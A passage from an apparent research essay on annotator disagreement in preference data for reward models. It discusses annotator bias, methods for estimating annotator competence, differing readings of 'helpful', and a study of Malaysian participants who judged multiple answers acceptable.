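Individual ratings let researchers compare an annotator's choices across pairs. Someone who picks the shorter answer in nine of ten pairs on which annotators disagreed probably prefers short answers, since random errors would favor long and short answers about equally. The same approach could help with HateXplain, where an annotator with a strict threshold should choose "hate speech" over "offensive" more often than others who labeled the same posts, while a careless annotator should err in both directions.

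*NUTMEG* (2025) uses a statistical model to jointly estimate each annotator's competence and whether groups of annotators consistently label things differently. This lets it discount spam without discounting a group that has its own view. But it accounts for differences only between groups, so a person whose values are unusual within their group could still look incompetent.

Consistent answers don't always show why annotators disagree. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each will answer consistently, though the two may have the same values. Clearer instructions might remove their disagreement, but researchers would first have to discover the misunderstanding by asking the annotators what they meant.

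In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysian participants to judge whether each of three answers to a prompt was acceptable, with a short written explanation. Three participants judged the answers to each of the 107 prompts. On 79% of the prompts, two or more answers were each acceptable to at least two of the three participants. A system that keeps only one winner would discard the other acceptable answers.

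That percentage is less informative than it looks, because participants accepted 65% of all the answers they judged. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of the prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The written reasons are better evidence because they show people often had coherent local or practical grounds for accepting an answer that didn't win.

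Chua and colleagues illustrate the point with the date of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore joined. A participant who accepts both answers would still have to pick one in a forced comparison, and the reward model would learn from a preference the participant doesn't have.

Stated reasons can be rationalizations, as in the kidney interviews, so they work best together with repeated questions. Developers could save effort by collecting both only where annotators are divided. For the student-aid question, developers could show the pair again to the annotators who chose the answer with the Pell Grant information and ask why they wanted that information.
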